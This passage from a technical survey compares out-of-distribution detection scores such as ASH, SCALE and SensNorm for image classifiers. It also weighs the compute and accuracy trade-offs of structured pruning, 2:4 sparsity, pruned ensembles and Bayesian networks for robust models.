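On ImageNet, the energy score had an FPR95 of 58.41%. Removing activations alone (ASH-P) reduced this to 50.32%, while removing activations and changing the surviving values reduced it to 22.73% (ASH-B) and 22.80% (ASH-S).

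The performance of ASH-S depends heavily on its details. Multiplying by $r$ instead of $e^r$ raised FPR95 to 36.72%. Using one cutoff for all images instead of a separate cutoff for each raised it to 54.74%, which loses most of the benefit. When Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH-S in an earlier layer of the network, classification accuracy fell to 5%.

### Whether removal or rescaling does the work

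ASH-S removes small activations and also scales up the rest, so its success does not show that sparse activations help. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of scaling in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*. Their method, SCALE, computes the factor $e^r$ as ASH-S does, but multiplies all the activations by it and removes none.

Suppose a normal input has activations (4, 3, 3, 2), a foreign one has (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5), and the output is the sum of the activations. Keeping only the two largest activations reduces the output from 12 to 7 for the normal input, so $r = 12/7 \approx 1.71$, and from 6 to 5 for the foreign one, so $r = 6/5 = 1.2$.

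| Treatment | Normal | Foreign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Removal only (ASH-P) | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Removal and rescaling (ASH-S) | 38.9 | 16.6 | 2.3 |
| Rescaling only (SCALE) | 66.6 | 19.9 | 3.3 |

Removal reduces the normal input's total activation by 42% and the foreign input's by only 17%, because the normal input's activation is spread more evenly. Rescaling gives a larger boost to inputs with more evenly spread activation.

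Xu and colleagues argue that real networks behave this way if the activations follow a bell curve with negative values replaced by zero, and if the ratio of the curve's mean to its standard deviation is higher for normal inputs. Their proof relies on a rough approximation, but the conclusion can be checked directly from their formulas for the averages. When the ratio is 1, the largest 15% of activations make up 35% of the total, and the factor $e^r$ is about 17. When the ratio is 0.5, they make up 44%, and the factor is about 10.

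The theory does not determine how many activations to count as small. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC rose as the cutoff increased to the 85th percentile, then declined. They link the decline to a fall in a quantity from their proof, but that quantity keeps rising, from 1.55 at the 85th percentile to 2.06 at the 95th. Their other explanation, that $r$ becomes a noisier estimate when fewer activations are above the cutoff, is more convincing.

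Together, the two papers report results for all four versions on the same networks and test sets. All figures are FPR95 values obtained with the energy score.

| Treatment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.55% | 68.45% | 58.41% |
| Removal only (ASH-P) | 23.45% | 64.53% | 50.32% |
| Removal and rescaling (ASH-S) | 15.05% | 41.40% | 22.80% |
| Rescaling only (SCALE) | 12.57% | 38.99% | 20.05% |

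Rescaling gives most of the improvement, and adding removal to it makes results two to three points worse. The percentiles differ between rows, so small gaps may partly reflect tuning, but tuning is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap on ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues conclude that removing activations harms detection even when used alone. In their plot, AUROC falls steadily as they remove more activations. Djurisic and colleagues found the opposite on all three tasks, with AUROC on ImageNet rising from 86.17% to 89.04%. The use of different OOD images may explain the disagreement.

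Another experiment by Djurisic and colleagues suggests that removing activations does have some value. They replaced the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10, which destroyed any information in their sizes. With 65% of the activations removed, FPR95 was 45.37%, better than with the unmodified energy score. Every image kept the same number of activations, so the useful information must have come from which units survived.

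Sparsity is therefore at most a minor cause of ASH's improvement. The ratio $r$ still measures how concentrated an input's activations are, and SCALE works by measuring this concentration without increasing it. Xu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about DICE, which applies one fixed mask to the weights instead of choosing activations separately for each input.

### Results on OpenOOD and later methods

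The ImageNet results so far come from older collections of OOD images. Xu and colleagues also used OpenOOD v1.5, which provides separate validation outliers for tuning. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, along with the modified network's classification accuracy.

| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% | 76.18% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% | 76.18% |
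| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 75.58% |
| ASH-S | 79.63% | 96.47% | 75.51% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% | 76.18% |

SCALE preserves accuracy because multiplying all of an input's activations by one positive number leaves the order of the classes practically unchanged. It beats ASH-S by 1.7 points on near-OOD inputs and by a negligible amount on far-OOD ones, though ASH-S was slightly better on textures. Near-OOD detection is still poor, since even SCALE ranks almost one in five pairs of normal and near-OOD images in the wrong order.

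Xu and colleagues raised the near result to 84.01% by fine-tuning the network for ten more passes through the data, with more emphasis on images with a high $r$. Ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 82.67%, so about half of the gain came from the extra training.

*AdaSCALE* (2025) extends the rescaling idea. On a ResNet-50 with the same kind of fine-tuning, it reports AUROC improvements over SCALE of 5.82% for near inputs and 1.21% for far ones. These percentages must be relative, because it also reports a 20.46% reduction in the false positive rate for far inputs, which in absolute terms would cut that rate from 20.77% almost to zero. AdaSCALE's near AUROC is therefore about 80.9%, compared with 76.41% for SCALE in the same experiment.

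That is a clear gain within the experiment, but still below the 84.01% that Xu and colleagues published for SCALE with their own fine-tuned network. The two papers' networks or settings evidently differ, so only a comparison on identical weights would show how much progress AdaSCALE makes.

A harder version of the benchmark also counts altered pictures of known classes, such as blurred photographs, as normal. In *AdaSCALE*'s tests, SCALE's near AUROC on this version was 48.40%, slightly worse than guessing, and AdaSCALE's relative gain of 5.87% raises it only to about 51%. Neither score therefore reliably distinguishes a familiar object pictured in fog or poor lighting from an unfamiliar object.

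All these tests used dense classifiers. Anyone who adds DICE to a pruned network should recompute the average contributions after the final retraining. The percentile for ASH or SCALE may also need retuning, since pruning can change how activation is spread across units.

### SensNorm: weight sensitivity as a detector

DICE and related methods use only the last layer, whereas Ayle and colleagues proposed a score that uses every weight in the network. It starts from SNIP's pruning score, $|w_i\,g_i|$. SNIP keeps the weights that matter for the data it is given, so out-of-distribution data should produce high scores for a different set of weights.

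Their method, SensNorm, keeps the sign of the product. For a batch $B$ with gradient $g_i(B)$ for weight $w_i$, it computes

$$u_i(B) = \frac{w_i\,g_i(B) - m_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad S(B) = \Big(\sum_i |u_i(B)|^5\Big)^{1/5}$$

where $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of the product on the training data. A large $S$ means that the batch is probably anomalous.

The product's sign shows whether enlarging a weight would raise or lower the loss. Suppose the product averages 0.02 on the training data with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a test batch gives −0.02. The signed value is four standard deviations from the training mean, but its absolute value is the same as the mean's.

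The ℓ5 distance emphasises the largest deviations. If 1,000 weights each deviate by 1, their ℓ2 distance is 31.6 and their ℓ5 distance is 4.0. If a single weight deviates by 10, both distances are 10. The ℓ5 distance therefore gives one extreme weight a higher score than many small deviations. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ stops weights that vary a lot on normal data from dominating the sum.

Ayle and colleagues compared SensNorm with MSP and with GradNorm, an earlier detector that uses the size of the gradients. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

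| Batch size and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | FGSM images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, MSP | 98.5% | 92.7% | 87.7% | 84.5% |
| 5, GradNorm | 99.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| 5, SensNorm | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| 2, MSP | 92.2% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| 2, GradNorm | 98.8% | 92.9% | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| 2, SensNorm | 97.3% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 87.3% |
| 1, MSP | 90.3% | 83.3% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
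| 1, GradNorm | 96.7% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| 1, SensNorm | 93.7% | 85.2% | 80.6% | 79.0% |

SensNorm is the best of the three scores for batches of five. For pairs and single images, GradNorm is usually as good or better, and it is clearly better on house numbers. At a batch size of 100, SensNorm reached at least 99.9% on every test, but MSP reached 100% on three of the four kinds of input shown here.

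Much of the success with batches comes from pooling several images. By the earlier formula for averaged scores, pooling five independent images would raise an AUROC of 85.2% to about 99.0%, close to SensNorm's measured 99.2% for CIFAR-100. The same calculation raises MSP from 83.3% to 98.5%, well above its measured 92.7%, so combining the softmax scores better might close most of the gap.

SensNorm's most striking advantage is on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of the required 0 to 1. It detected these perfectly at every batch size, while MSP performed close to chance and GradNorm scored about 33%. This is a realistic formatting error, but checking for pixel values above 1 would catch almost every case without a neural network.

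### The cost of gradients and batches

DICE and SCALE add very little computation to an ordinary prediction. SensNorm needs a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Scoring a batch therefore takes about three times as much computation as classifying it. SensNorm also stores two numbers for every weight. For a ResNet18 with 11 million weights, these take up about 90 megabytes at 32 bits per number, twice the size of the network.

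Scoring a single image takes more computation because the gradient from one image is noisy. Ayle and colleagues reduce the noise by adding rotated, flipped and otherwise transformed copies of the image. Three rotations, two flips and the original make six images, which take about 18 times the computation of a single prediction, and the other transformations add more. The same amount of computation could instead be used to run several networks and average their outputs.

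SensNorm also needs labels to compute the usual classification loss, but new inputs have none, so any implementation has to use something in place of the label, such as the network's own prediction. Ayle and colleagues do not specify what they used, which makes the method harder to reproduce.

Batches suit a system whose inputs arrive in groups from one source, such as consecutive frames from a camera. However, consecutive frames resemble each other, so five of them carry less information than the five images in a test batch. Batches are less useful when each input comes from a different user. If one image in five is foreign, averaging the gradient over the batch reduces that image's influence to a fifth, and a flagged batch does not show which image triggered the flag.

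The threshold also depends on batch size. Random variation in an average gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it is about 4.5 times larger for batches of five than for batches of 100. A threshold set on large batches would flag many normal small batches.

### Attackers who target the detector

None of the papers on these methods tests its detector against an attacker who tries to evade it. Djurisic and colleagues say that adversarial defence is out of scope. Ayle and colleagues include FGSM images among their anomalies, but FGSM is designed only to cause a wrong classification. The 98.8% AUROC for batches of five therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or ignores it.

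An attacker with full access would include the detector in the objective. If $S(x)$ is an anomaly score, they could search for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; L(w, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\,S(x+\delta)$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more effort into looking normal. To get a foreign image accepted, they could drop the first term and simply lower $S$. With DICE this is straightforward, because the mask is fixed and the energy score has an ordinary gradient. SCALE's factor also changes smoothly except when two activations swap places around the cutoff.

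Attacking SensNorm takes more work because its score already contains a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. Standard software can compute this, but in ReLU networks parts of the result may be zero or uninformative. A simple attack could therefore fail even if the detector is insecure, and several defences built on sparse activations first appeared to work for this reason. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences, which is good reason to expect an attack designed for SensNorm to do considerably better than FGSM.

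A fair test would count an attack as successful only if the network misclassifies the image and the detector accepts it at the threshold used in deployment. Suppose the network still classifies 45% of attacked images correctly and the detector flags 40% of the misclassified ones. The attack then succeeds on 33% of images, which can't be determined from robust accuracy or AUROC alone.

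## Cutting the cost of robust models and detectors with structured sparsity

The detection scores in the previous section all need the full network, and an ensemble needs several networks. Structured pruning can reduce the memory and computing time they require. In the experiments so far, it saves a great deal of memory but less time than expected from the number of weights removed.

### Why scattered zeros rarely save time

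A GPU multiplies matrices in blocks and can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. If pruning removes 90% of the weights at random positions, the chance that a block of 16 × 16 weights is empty is $0.9^{256}$, about two in a trillion, so the GPU still does practically all the original work. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) cites this irregularity as one reason scattered zeros are poorly suited to modern GPUs, and predicts that sparse models will be inefficient on other hardware too.

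Structured pruning makes the weight matrices smaller. Removing half the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers turns a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix into a 500 × 500 one, with a quarter of the multiplications. It also reduces the number of activations the network holds in memory. These savings require rebuilding the network without the removed units, because a filter masked to zero takes as long to compute as before.

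The sparse tensor cores in NVIDIA's chips offer a compromise. Under the 2:4 pattern, the chip stores two of every four weights along with their positions, selects the two matching inputs and does half the multiplications. *RT-Lynx* (2026) lists 2:4 for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, 1:2 for a longer format and 4:8 for 4-bit numbers. All three patterns remove half the weights, so a network with 90% of its weights removed gains no more from these cores than one with 50% removed.

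The actual speedup from 2:4 sparsity depends on the size of the matrices. Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *SlideSparse*, measured slightly over twice the dense speed for large 8-bit integer matrices on an A100 chip. But *Mind the Approximation* (2026) found that DeiT-B, a vision transformer, ran at only 0.8 times the dense speed with 2:4 on an A100 and 0.5 times on the newer H100, apparently because its layers were the wrong size. ResNet18 is smaller than DeiT-B, so it is worth timing with 2:4 before relying on a speedup.

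The fixed 2:4 pattern can also remove too many weights. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3, a language model, its average accuracy on reasoning tests was 54.0% with all its weights, 51.6% with two of every eight removed (6:8) and 15.3% with two of every four removed (2:4). The chips do not support 6:8, so Shao and colleagues rewrote each block of eight weights as three overlapping groups of four, covering positions 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8, with at most two non-zero weights in each. The chip then processes 12 entries instead of eight, but at twice the speed, so it runs 8/6 ≈ 1.33 times as fast as with dense weights. They measured this 1.33-times speedup on a model with 7 billion weights.

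In *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) conclude that the potential of sparsity is still largely unused in production systems. They attribute this partly to companies competing on accuracy before cost, and partly to how hard the gains are to predict.

### Ensembles

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble helps with unfamiliar inputs because independently trained networks tend to classify them differently. If two networks give an unfamiliar image probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each prediction has high confidence, but their average is (0.5, 0.5). On a familiar image, the predictions are usually similar, so their average still has high confidence.

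Ayle and colleagues tested whether pruning could reduce the resource use of ensembles enough to make them practical. They used a structured version of CroPit to remove 80% of the neurons and channels from AlexNets, then trained the networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows resource use relative to one dense network.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | Training time | Inference time | Memory |
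|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense | 85% | 83% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five dense | 90% | 89% | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Five pruned | 88.4% | 89% | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0.42 |

The memory saving is the strongest result. Together, the five pruned networks use less than half the memory of one dense network, are 3.4 points more accurate, and score six points higher on AUROC. Each pruned network needs about 8% of a dense network's memory, which is plausible because removing 80% of the units in every layer leaves 4% of the weights between layers and 20% of the activations.

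Pruning removed nearly all the weights but cut inference time by only 21%. CIFAR-10 images are so small that much of the time probably goes into starting each operation and moving data, which pruning hardly changes. The speedup might be greater with larger images or batches. Based on the measured times, four dense networks would run as fast as the five pruned ones, so someone with plenty of memory has little reason to prune.

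The experiment also lacks the most informative baseline, an ensemble of five AlexNets designed to be narrow from the start. Structured pruning before training produces an ordinary narrow network, so this ensemble might do just as well. The results support using pruned ensembles to detect unfamiliar images with fewer computational resources, but Ayle and colleagues did not test the ensembles' robustness to adversarial attacks.

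### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network of the kind Ayle and colleagues used learns a mean $w_i$ and a standard deviation $t_i$ for every weight. For each prediction it draws the weights at random from these distributions, and averaging several predictions has much the same effect as an ensemble. The pruning score is the signal-to-noise ratio

$$s_i = \left|\frac{w_i}{t_i}\right|$$

A weight with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 scores 4, while one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 scores 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the first, but pruning by this score removes the second because its value is more uncertain. To remove whole units, Ayle and colleagues add up the scores of the weights in each unit.

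They removed half the units of Conv6, a small convolutional network, and averaged five predictions per image:

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense | 87.4% | 83.4% | 1 |
| Bayesian dense | 86.4% | 87.3% | 2.6 |
| Bayesian, pruned after training | 86.5% | 88.3% | 1.6 |
| Bayesian, pruned during training | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.6 |

Pruning cut the Bayesian network's inference time by 38%, a larger reduction than in the ensemble, even though it removed a smaller share of the units. The pruned network's AUROC is only one point higher than the dense Bayesian network's, with no spread reported between training runs, so it is safest to treat detection as unchanged. Most of the pruned network's advantage over the ordinary network comes from the Bayesian method.

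Storage should fall too, although Ayle and colleagues did not report it. A Bayesian network stores two numbers per weight, but halving the units in neighbouring layers leaves a quarter of the weights between them, so those layers would take up half the space of the ordinary dense version.

### Removing filters from robust classifiers

The benchmark by Piras and colleagues includes four adversarial pruning methods that can remove whole filters. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the last column shows results for removing individual weights.

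| Method | Filters, 50% | Filters, 75% | Filters, 90% | Clean accuracy, filters, 90% | Single weights, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 45.58% | 45.21% | 44.30% | 78.41% | 42.93% |
| HARP | 42.73% | 42.09% | 41.59% | 77.88% | 45.40% |
| ADMM | 42.68% | 40.79% | 37.30% | 70.53% | 43.68% |
| PwoA | 44.79% | 37.85% | 28.56% | 76.41% | 45.35% |

At 90% sparsity, removing filters instead of single weights lowered HARP's robust accuracy by about four points, ADMM's by six and PwoA's by 17. As with single-weight pruning, PwoA's clean accuracy did not reflect most of its loss in robustness.

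TwinRep did slightly better when removing filters than when removing single weights. Any mask that removes whole filters is also a permitted mask for single weights, so structure can't be an advantage in itself. TwinRep's search for single weights must have found a worse mask, or its training run went less well. TwinRep's lead over HARP also depends on the task. On house numbers, HARP's ResNet18 was ahead at all three sparsities, by 45.82% to 37.33% at 50% sparsity and by a negligible margin at 90%.

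The benchmark doesn't measure speed, and speed can't be worked out from a sparsity figure alone. Piras and colleagues use "parameter" for a single weight or a whole filter, so 90% sparsity could mean two things. Removing 90% of the filters in every layer leaves about 1% of the weights between layers, while removing filters until 10% of the weights are left keeps about a third of the filters. Counting the remaining weights shows which was done, and timing the rebuilt network shows how fast it is.

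Barsbey and colleagues warn that concentrating a layer's weight in a few units makes the layer more sensitive to attack. PwoA's collapse is consistent with this warning, though nobody has checked whether concentrated weights caused it. TwinRep lost only 1.3 points between 50% and 90% sparsity, so a large loss is not inevitable. The risk justifies testing the network with an attack after every pruning run, but it is not large enough to rule out filter pruning.

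Combining moderate pruning with lower precision, as Barsbey and colleagues suggest, also saves storage. Removing half the filters leaves about a quarter of the weights, and storing those in 8 bits instead of 32 reduces the model to about a sixteenth of its original size, smaller than if 90% of the weights were removed at full precision. The benchmark does not cover this combination, so its robust accuracy would have to be measured.

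### Efficient Ensemble Defense

Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, propose building a robust ensemble from a single network. Their method, Efficient Ensemble Defense (EED), works as follows:

1. Train one dense network adversarially.
2. Prune it with four different importance scores. One starts from weight magnitude, as in HYDRA and HARP, one uses the curvature of the loss, one uses the scaling factors in batch normalisation, and one traces importance back from the final layer.
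3. Repeat this for three overlapping parts of the training data, which gives 12 sub-models.
4. Choose a small team whose members fail on different images, and train it together with penalties for misclassification and for non-zero weights.
5. For each new image, run the sub-models one at a time and average their predictions. Stop early depending on the confidence of the average and how much the last sub-model changed it.

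Step 4 measures diversity as

$$RD = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{two}}}{p_{\text{one}}}$$

where $p_{\text{one}}$ is the chance that a random sub-model fails under attack and $p_{\text{two}}$ is the chance that two random ones both fail. Suppose two sub-models each fail on 40% of attacked images. If they fail on the same images, RD is 0. If both fail on only 10%, RD is 0.75, just above the threshold of 0.7 that Jung and Song use.

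To reach 80% sparsity overall, they prune each sub-model to 95%, so four sub-models fit within the limit. These are their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Sparsity | EED, clean | EED, AutoAttack | Best other pruning method, AutoAttack | EED, reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (one dense network) | 87.05% | 48.02% | | 1.00 |
| 50% | 88.07% | 52.35% | 48.45% | 1.64 |
| 80% | 86.13% | 48.13% | 45.36% | 1.86 |
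| 90% | 83.26% | 46.85% | 46.49% | 2.51 |
| 95% | 74.36% | 45.69% | 46.10% | 3.27 |

At 80% sparsity, EED matches the dense network's robust accuracy and beats the best single pruned network by almost three points. The advantage disappears at higher sparsity, which Jung and Song attribute to less diverse sub-models. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 ensemble at 90% sparsity reached 26.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 28.79% for the dense network and 24.75% for TwinRep.

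The speed figures are hard to accept as they stand. The results for the seven competing methods at 90% sparsity are identical to Piras and colleagues' results for removing single weights, yet Jung and Song report that these networks run 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast as the dense one. Removing single weights leaves scattered zeros, which would give almost no speedup on an ordinary GPU, and Jung and Song do not explain how they timed the networks. EED follows HARP's procedure for making masks, which scores individual weights, so its zeros are probably scattered too. If the hardware multiplies by every zero, four sub-models could take up to four times as long as the dense network.

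The robustness figures also need an independent check. At 50% sparsity, stopping early raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.76% to 52.35%. Jung and Song suggest this is because the members of a large ensemble interfere with each other, but it could also be because a hard stopping decision can disrupt the gradients that most of AutoAttack relies on. A better test would create adversarial images by attacking the average of all the sub-models, then try them on the system with early stopping. An attacker could also try to prevent early stopping so that every sub-model runs. At 50% sparsity, this would cut the reported speed-up from 1.64 to 1.27.

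Some of the tables appear to contain copying mistakes. The clean accuracies listed for five competing methods at 95% sparsity match the benchmark's results at 99%, while their AutoAttack accuracies match the benchmark's results at 95%. EED's accuracies on house numbers are identical at 50% and 80% sparsity, both on clean images and under all four attacks.

Jung and Song acknowledge that EED takes more training than ordinary adversarial pruning. It needs 100 passes for the dense network, 20 passes of pruning and 40 of fine-tuning for each sub-model, and then 80 for the ensemble. The dense network in the comparison was trained for only the first 100 passes, so the extra training may account for some of the result.

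### Choosing between one dense network, one pruned network and an ensemble

Suppose a team wants to run a robust CIFAR-10 classifier on a small device, where a dense ResNet18 takes 20 milliseconds per image. They rebuild a TwinRep network without its removed filters, and it takes 8 milliseconds. Both times are invented for this example, but the accuracies come from the experiments above.

| Option | Clean | AutoAttack | Storage | Time per image |
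|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense network | 87.05% | 48.02% | 45 MB | 20 ms |
| One TwinRep network, 90% of filters removed | 78.41% | 44.30% | under 5 MB | 8 ms |
| EED, 80% sparsity | 86.13% | 48.13% | about 15 MB | 11 to 80 ms |

The ensemble needs 9 MB to store its 2.2 million weights and nearly 6 MB for four masks that record the weights' positions. Its shortest time applies if the device achieves the reported speed-up, and its longest applies if the device runs all four sub-models and multiplies by every zero.

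If the device has 64 MB of storage and 30 milliseconds per image, the dense network is the best choice. Pruning would save resources that aren't needed, and the ensemble would add complexity without measurably improving robustness.

Only the TwinRep network fits within 16 MB and 10 milliseconds. It loses about four points of robust accuracy and nine of clean accuracy, although the two experiments trained their networks differently, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. The team should also train a small dense network of the same shape, because Ye and colleagues found that when adversarial training worked, such networks were usually only slightly less robust than filter-pruned ones.

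With 16 MB and 100 milliseconds available, the ensemble becomes worth trying, provided it stays robust under a stronger attack. The device also needs enough working memory, because ordinary software may expand each sub-model to its full 45 MB while running it.

If the main task is to flag unfamiliar images, applying a score such as SCALE to a single network is the least resource-intensive first step. An ensemble of narrow networks like Ayle and colleagues' is the next thing to try when memory is scarce but inference can take nearly four times as long.
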